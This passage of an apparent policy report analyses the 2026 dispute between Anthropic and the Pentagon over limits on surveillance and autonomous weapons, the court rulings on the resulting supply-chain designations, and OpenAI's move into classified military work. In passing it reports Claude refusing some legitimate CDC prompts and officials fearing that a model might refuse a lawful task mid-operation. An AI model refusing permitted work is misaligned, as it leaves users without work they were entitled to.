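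Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the company's proposals were based on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. That month he also published an essay calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". This gave the Pentagon some reason to think Anthropic was making a political argument as well as warning about defects in its product.

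On Tuesday, 24 February, Hegseth, his deputy, his general counsel and several other senior officials met Amodei in Washington. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses".

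Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that officials wanted to use the act to make Anthropic adapt its model, without any safeguards. Such an order might have required retraining Claude, which goes further than deleting two contract clauses. A defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could challenge the order in court by arguing that the act covers ordinary commercial products, not custom software for sensitive government work.

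The Pentagon also needed the Anthropic tools it was threatening to ban. "We need them and we need them now," one official told Axios before the meeting. According to Michigan Public (2026), officials said they planned to keep using the tools whatever the company wanted.

On the night of Wednesday, 25 February, the Pentagon sent what officials called their best and final offer, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. Michael told CBS News the next day that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own existing policies on autonomous weapons. He said it had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board.

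These concessions did little to address Anthropic's objections. The company objected that existing law allows too much surveillance, so a promise to respect that law did not answer it. On weapons, the Pentagon offered to acknowledge policies that it could later rewrite. A place on an ethics board would have let Anthropic give advice, but Michael did not say it would let the company stop anything.

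On Thursday, 26 February, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement. He repeated the demand for "all lawful purposes" and said that no company would dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions. Amodei then refused the demand, saying the new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). He added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Michael replied that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the military himself.

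Parnell appears to concede both of Anthropic's points. If the Pentagon did not want the banned uses, it could have agreed to ban them. But he called mass surveillance illegal, so he may have been ruling out only the kind the law already forbids, while Amodei was mainly worried about the kind it permits. His statement was also a social-media post, which doesn't bind the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what counts as lawful. Toropin and O'Brien note that Hegseth had fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force a year earlier and said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks".

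On the morning of Friday, 27 February, Michael said the Pentagon was still open to talks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Open to AI Talks With Anthropic Up to Friday Deadline* (2026). By the afternoon the main obstacle was bulk data about Americans. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on The New York Times and The Atlantic, reports that Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed chatbot queries and credit-card transactions.

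Anthropic offered instead to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The offer fits the company's stated reasoning, because the act regulates how agencies gather intelligence, whereas agencies can buy commercial data without a warrant. If the reports are accurate, the Pentagon was asking for something very close to Amodei's example of legal mass surveillance. Parnell could still have been telling the truth under his narrower definition.

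Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation a little over an hour later. Negotiations continued. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but the company received formal notice of the designation that evening.

Anthropic had about as much bargaining power as a supplier could hope for. Its model was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, and officials admitted they needed it. Anthropic still failed to keep two clauses that the Pentagon had previously accepted. This is considerable evidence that suppliers must accept the state's terms, although Michael's email suggests a compromise was possible.

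### What each side could fairly claim

Michael gave the best version of the Pentagon's case on a podcast in March. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that the question to Palantir made him wonder what would happen if the software failed, or refused a request, during the next raid. When he told Hegseth, the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment", realising how much they depended on one company. Michael said he wanted several suppliers, all on the same terms.

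In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had already rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Michael also told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations. It may have meant exceptions as a concession, but no commander would want to depend on calling the company during an attack.

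These are good reasons to have a second supplier and to test models thoroughly, but weak reasons to delete the two limits. A refusal during a raid would come from the model's training, which deleting a contract clause does not change. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so they could not have interrupted an operation, and they gave Americans less protection from surveillance than the public argument implied.

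Anthropic could point out that the military had worked under both limits for more than a year, and that Amodei knew of no operation the limits had obstructed. He also promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and to keep Claude available in the meantime, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he wanted to control the military. Republican Senator Thom Tillis thought the Pentagon should have listened in private to a company that was turning down business because it feared the consequences.

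The Pentagon would reply that a buyer may reasonably reject a clause even if the clause does not hinder it today. If one supplier could add its own limits to the law, others might ask to do the same. Congress is also a better place than a contract negotiation to decide how much surveillance Americans should be under. But Congress had not dealt with the problem Amodei described, and until it did, a supplier that accepted "all lawful uses" would be agreeing to the uses that this gap in the law allowed.

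Other critics think Anthropic had already conceded far too much. Open's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* says the company was "hardly a pacifist" and had worked aggressively to bring Claude into national security. Anthropic says in its complaint that it "substantially agreed" to all lawful uses except two. Amodei told CBS News that the company objected to only 1 or 2% of what the Pentagon wanted, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*.

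This criticism is largely correct about the facts. In 2024 Anthropic's exceptions for governments kept the bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By February 2026 it insisted on only two limits, and the Pentagon already had permission for offensive cyber operations. The public record does not show which of the other bans a signed agreement would have kept. A defender could say that Anthropic kept the limits where the law was weakest or the technology least reliable, and left the rest to the government's own rules. However, it isn't obvious that the law restrains a disinformation campaign abroad any better than it restrains buying Americans' location data.

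### The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026 Anthropic also revised its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a headline, CBS News described the company as narrowing its safety pledge "amid" the Pentagon dispute.

Little besides timing connects the two. In the district court's account of the emails and the meeting on 24 February, the two sides argued about what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned "all lawful uses", not the precautions Anthropic takes with its own models. The policy had affected government work in one respect, because Anthropic's published exceptions applied only to models at the policy's AI Safety Level 2. That restriction appears in none of the reported demands.

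Anthropic risked a great deal to keep two limits on a customer while its revision loosened a promise about its own conduct. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that the company will honor its other safety commitments when they become hard to keep.

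## The penalties on Anthropic and the two court rulings

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. Over the next five days the government imposed four penalties on the company. It had also threatened a fifth measure but never used it. By the end of September a judge in San Francisco had struck down three of the penalties, and a federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the other.

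| Measure | What it did, or would have done | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Force Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits | Threatened, never used |
| President Trump's order | Stop every federal agency from using Anthropic's products | Struck down in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Stop any company that works with the military from doing any business with Anthropic | Struck down in August |
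| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's national-security systems | Struck down in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld in September, rehearing requested |

### How each measure worked

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so no judge had to decide whether it could make Anthropic drop the two limits or retrain Claude. The threat did later become evidence of what the Pentagon really thought of the company.

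In a social-media post on 27 February that cited no statute, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned it the next day, and the Treasury had removed it by the following week. None of these agencies fights wars, so the order went well beyond the Pentagon's complaint.

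Hegseth's post barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power.

The two formal designations followed on 3 March. They were the first of their kind against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

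Congress wrote what became section 3252 because it worried that a globalised electronics industry had left military networks open to attack. The section covers the risk that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert a national-security system, such as one used for intelligence or for commanding troops, or could "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which milder measures he considered. The section gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business.

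Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and has a broader definition of supply chain risk, which became the main issue on appeal. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under this section can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Congress gave only that court the power to review these exclusions, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts. MeriTalk reported that the designation stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, but a company that supplies boots could still use it for its emails.

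### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Her first ground was retaliation. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government can still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

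The government argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been arguing in public about the proper limits on the state's use of AI, and speech on a subject of that importance doesn't lose its protection when the subject comes up in a negotiation. She relied on officials' words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the four-page memo that supplied the whole rationale for the designation, Emil Michael complained that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had also announced the penalties online before the formal process began, which Lin thought made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

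By the undisputed account of the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum to accept "all lawful uses" but did not ask it to stop criticising the Pentagon. This suggests that Anthropic's refusal was enough to trigger the designation, even without its criticism of the Pentagon.

Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years while praising the company, and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news. She also pointed out that the government's lawyers had said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Her second answer is better, because Hegseth had offered to drop the designation in exchange for a signature, which would not have reassured officials who really feared secret sabotage.

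She also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with any real fear of Anthropic. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential under the Defense Production Act, Michael had emailed that a deal was "very close" the day after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model. Hegseth's idea is less contradictory than it looks, because a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But a Pentagon that feared sabotage probably wouldn't want to force a resentful company to build it a special version of the model.

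Her second ground was due process. The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to reply before the government labels it a security risk and bars it from contracts. Anthropic got neither, and Lin thought a reply would have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic can't reach it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

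The third ground was the statute, section 3252, which Lin read as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered any milder measure before asserting that none would work. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

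Lin made clear that the Pentagon could take the obvious milder measure and stop buying Claude. Her orders do not require it to use Anthropic's products or stop it from choosing another vendor or lawfully ending its contracts. They protect Anthropic from punishment but give it no right to supply the military on its own terms. Anthropic also lost its argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, but the other violations still barred agencies from carrying out his order.

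### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted.

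On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges Katsas and Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion.

The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that "any person" will manipulate how a product is built or run so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" meant hostile interference, but Katsas held that it requires no bad motive. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On his reading, Anthropic would be manipulating the product if it trained Claude to refuse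 a lawful military task, even if the refusal was sensible and the company had announced it in advance.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door into Claude and no remote "kill switch". The majority did not accept this as an answer, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military could keep an old version that it had tested and liked, but that version would soon be outdated, so whoever trains the next one has some control over what the military can do.

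This is true, since the Pentagon's tests reduce the risk but can't cover every situation that will arise in use. But the same reasoning applies to every company that trains models for the military, and the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If OpenAI controls its filters for classified work, as it says it does, they would give it more power to block a use than Anthropic had. The difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, mainly because the company had refused a contract term.

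The majority also said the Pentagon did not have to try anything milder. Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. The judges thought the urgency justified acting without advance notice and hearing from Anthropic afterwards. They considered any error in the notice harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported Anthropic's complaint that the government should have told it sooner about that refusal. Anthropic could also fairly doubt how seriously Hegseth had considered its response, since he had declared in his original post that "This decision is final."

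On retaliation, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that this advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term" that the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. This was an easier question than the one Lin answered, which mostly concerned Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute.

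### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The statute lists the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and words in a list usually help explain one another. She therefore read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

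Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. A defender of the majority could answer that Congress put "maliciously" before another verb but not before "manipulate". Still, under the majority's reading, a firm that openly sells software with a feature switched off could count as a supply-chain risk, which would be an odd thing for Congress to list alongside sabotage.

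Henderson also said that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings don't formally conflict, because each court reviewed a different decision under a different law. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", and Lin read it to require covert subversion as well. Section 4713 covers "any person", and the D.C. Circuit majority read it to include open restrictions too. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252's narrower definition. As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but civilian agencies don't have to obey Trump's order.

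The two courts' statements about the Constitution are harder to reconcile. Both designations rested largely on Michael's memo, which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. On due process, she relied on the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August decision about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That decision requires the government to give notice before acting unless it shows a specific need for speed. Lin saw no such need in Anthropic's case, but four weeks later Katsas and Rao did.

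The courts disagreed about retaliation partly because they reviewed different sets of government actions. Lin considered the designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which went far beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. If Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, the Pentagon would probably still have wanted Claude out of its systems, but the president would have been much less likely to make the federal housing finance agency stop using it.

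### The outside briefs and the petition for rehearing

The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. They had very different reasons to care about the case. Supporters also filed briefs with Lin. In one, technology trade associations described contracts terminated and "partnerships frozen", and feared that the government could treat their own members the same way without any findings or process. In another, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage the people who know the technology best from discussing how it could go wrong.

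Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that wants government work while keeping that control. This fairly describes Anthropic's position, though its control over Claude existed only on paper.

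On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and the Catholic theologians supported the request. Between them, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

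### What refusing cost

Anthropic told Lin that if all the penalties took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its two-year Pentagon contract. Most of the threatened loss therefore came from the government's power over Anthropic's other customers, not from losing the Pentagon's business.

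Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

The forecast of billions was never properly tested, because Lin suspended most of the penalties within a month. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and to a rise in the company's valuation. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. That was reasonable, because she had to decide what the penalties would do if they returned.

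Anthropic's revenue rose even though the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. This suggests that a fast-growing lab can survive exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain if the rest of its market stays open. The growth doesn't show how much business Anthropic lost, because revenue might have risen faster without the designation, and the ruling gives no figure for the business lost by August.

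The harm to Anthropic may also have grown since the appeal. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require that, but a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. A limited exclusion can therefore work a little like the general ban that Lin struck down.

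### What the next company to refuse could expect

Unless the full court reverses the decision, a lab that supplies the Pentagon and insists on limits stricter than the law's risks a designation under section 4713. It could be designated even if it has not broken a promise or altered a deployed model. No other court can review such a designation, so the lab could not seek a more favorable ruling elsewhere.

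It could not count on a quick remedy either. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule until September, about three weeks after that deadline. Even if Anthropic had won, the military was already supposed to have moved to other suppliers.

The lab would have better protection against wider punishment. Lin's ruling is a strong precedent against barring a critic from civilian agencies or telling contractors to cut all ties with it, although other judges don't have to follow it and the government can appeal. But much of her evidence came from officials who insulted the company in public and wrote down their reasons only afterwards. More disciplined officials could leave far less evidence. Lin also noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, and so could quietly pass over those that kept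 working with Anthropic.

A company that publicly explains its refusal has a stronger First Amendment claim than one that refuses silently, because the D.C. Circuit treated the refusal itself as a business decision. But the explanation may anger officials and make punishment more likely.

The rulings pose less risk to a lab that never supplies the Pentagon. Such a lab has no model in military systems that it could manipulate, and even Thayer accepts its right to decline. A designation could still affect it through contractors that use its products on Pentagon work, but it would have no defence contract to lose. Anthropic was more exposed because it had tried to influence the military's use of AI as a supplier that set conditions.

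The two rulings therefore partly support the claim that suppliers must accept the state's terms. Neither court held that the government can force a lab to sign, and the Defense Production Act remains untested. But the D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to respond to a failed negotiation by formally finding that the supplier is a security risk, which has consequences for the supplier's other customers. A lab with less commercial revenue than Anthropic might not be able to afford such a finding.

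## OpenAI, from a ban on military use to a classified contract

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified military work on 27 February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's move to exclude Anthropic. Two years earlier, its usage policy had banned military use.

### The usage policy before and after 10 January 2024

The old policy prohibited activities with a "high risk of physical harm". *RedAgent* (2024), a paper on automated attacks against chatbots, reproduces the list, which covered weapons development, "military and warfare", running critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and content that encourages self-harm. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quotes the policy's separate ban on "high risk government decision-making", whose examples included law enforcement and asylum.

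On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the page around a few general rules, one of which told users not to harm themselves or others. Three things changed for a military customer:

- **Military use:** OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" and put nothing in its place.
- **Weapons:** The old policy banned developing weapons. The new one banned developing *or using* them, which is slightly broader.
- **Other harm:** The new policy gave injuring people, destroying property and "unauthorized" breaches of a system's security as further examples. A government could argue that a hacking operation it has ordered is authorised.

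OpenAI's new policy banned certain acts instead of a type of customer. It allowed an army payroll office to use ChatGPT, which the old policy had prohibited.

OpenAI gave two explanations for dropping the ban. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security work, and that the change gave it "the ability to have these discussions". Anna Makanju, then its vice-president of global affairs, told Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) that people had thought the old "blanket prohibition on military" ruled out projects OpenAI considered worthwhile. The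 wish to pursue such work is the more convincing explanation, because "military and warfare" was already one of the clearest phrases in the policy.

Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a clear ban with flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought a rule about weapons alone would let OpenAI support military operations, including command and control, while disingenuously claiming not to work on weapons. The new policy did permit more, but the old one may not have restrained the military much, since OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and Microsoft was already selling GPT-4 to defence customers under its own terms.

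OpenAI also relaxed the rule on government decisions. By October 2025 its policy allowed customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as national security, migration and law enforcement if a human reviewed them.

### From cybersecurity to warfighting

The first projects fitted OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with a contest to build software that automatically finds and fixes security flaws. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

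In October 2024 OpenAI hired Palantir's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, for the same job. It also partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies, hoping to win Pentagon work, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). Stuckey's hiring alone is weak evidence of military ambitions, because any AI company needs someone to protect its systems.

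A week later OpenAI (2024) published a framework for national-security partnerships, under which its product-policy and national-security teams would review each proposed use. Its examples included logistics, translation and reducing civilian harm. The company still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

In December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military hardware. The partners planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and help forces "detect, assess and respond" to aerial attacks in real time, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). In their joint announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies emphasised protecting American and allied personnel. The purpose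 was defensive, but shooting down a drone destroys property, and software that helps decide which drone to shoot is at least close to being part of a weapon. OpenAI's ban on weapons left the company free to decide what counted as part of one, much as Suchman had predicted.

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million award in June 2025, a month before announcing the awards to all four labs together. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the work covered warfighting and office functions, and that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million of the award at the start. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI described the contract as the first partnership in a programme to offer governments custom models for national security.

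The 2025 award was an Other Transaction agreement, which lacks the standard procedure for contract disputes. The Intercept describes the classified deal of February 2026 as a later version of the same contract, so that deal may lack the procedure too.

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, on terms that allow "all lawful uses". Semafor reported that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. Some employees favoured it because they did not want to give xAI's Grok an advantage, a version of the replacement argument that adds a competitor's gain as a reason to sign.

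OpenAI took all these steps before the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum on 24 February. Like Google, it seems to have entered military work because it wanted to. The Pentagon's pressure mainly affects the terms of that work.

### What OpenAI signed on 27 February

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the company's talks with the Pentagon with staff on 27 February, just after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits Altman said the Pentagon would respect were essentially the ones Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI and the Pentagon had negotiated for only a few days. Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Tillipman.

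OpenAI said it wanted to give the military good models and calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and opposed the supply-chain designation. But Anthropic had bargaining power largely because it was the only supplier of a frontier model on classified networks. Whatever OpenAI intended, it weakened Anthropic's position by signing that day.

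Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, denied that the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI that it had just refused from Anthropic. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he wrote that OpenAI's contract refers to existing legal authorities and agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

The published wording supports Lewin. OpenAI announced three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract passage it published is narrower on each.

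OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons has no exceptions, but the contract stops the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct" them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, is vague about how much human judgment it requires. The Pentagon would therefore be the first to decide whether its policy requires human control of a particular weapon. The clause on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only decisions that already need human approval.

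The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" surveillance laws and related rules. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that letting AI analyse data that agencies lawfully buy about Americans might amount to mass surveillance. Anthropic wanted its contract to close this gap in the law.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security work, does not seem to have thought the gap existed. When someone asked on X whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, she answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) explains that this was wrong because a declassified government report from 2022 describes government purchases of such data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans'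 location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

A mistake about the law is especially serious in this contract because its limits consist largely of references to the law. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently, or that OpenAI might have known its red lines were "fake" and wanted public-relations cover.

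OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. This could soon matter, because Trump has since ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The published passage gives a date for the directive but none for the statutes, and the weapons clause refers only to "Department policy". Other parts of the contract may freeze all the laws and policies it cites, but the government might still be able to change how it interprets them.

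### The staff letter, the boycott and the amendments

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that technology workers also urged Amazon and Microsoft to back Anthropic. On 2 March, three days after signing the contract, OpenAI announced amendments to it. Tillipman attributes them to the public backlash rather than to any formal legal review.

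The first new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and states that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second adds that the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including when it uses personal data bought commercially.

On paper, the protesters won something substantial. The amendment covers the purchased data that worried Jain. Three days earlier, in his last talks with Anthropic, Emil Michael had reportedly insisted on permission to use such data. The new clause also omits the word "mass", so it could cover surveillance of a single person, which Anthropic's limit did not. Either the Pentagon quickly changed its mind or it thought the new wording allowed more than it seems to.

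Tillipman's analysis gives some reason to suspect the latter. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes detailed profiles of 40 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it intended to study the foreigner and obtained the rest incidentally. The published sentences also don't define "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

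Tillipman also thinks "Consistent with applicable laws" lets the Pentagon decide what the sentence prohibits. That argument is less convincing for purchased data, because agencies can already buy it legally. The second sentence would have very little effect if it banned only what the law bans.

OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This promise does not appear in the two new sentences. Rozenshtein said that a real restriction would be in the contract. Carson did not believe the contract contained one, partly because it would rule out intelligence analysis useful in the war with Iran. Even if the promise were binding, it would apply to specific agencies rather than to intelligence work in general, so intelligence staff at an ordinary military headquarters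 could presumably still use the model. The exclusion may also be temporary, since Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

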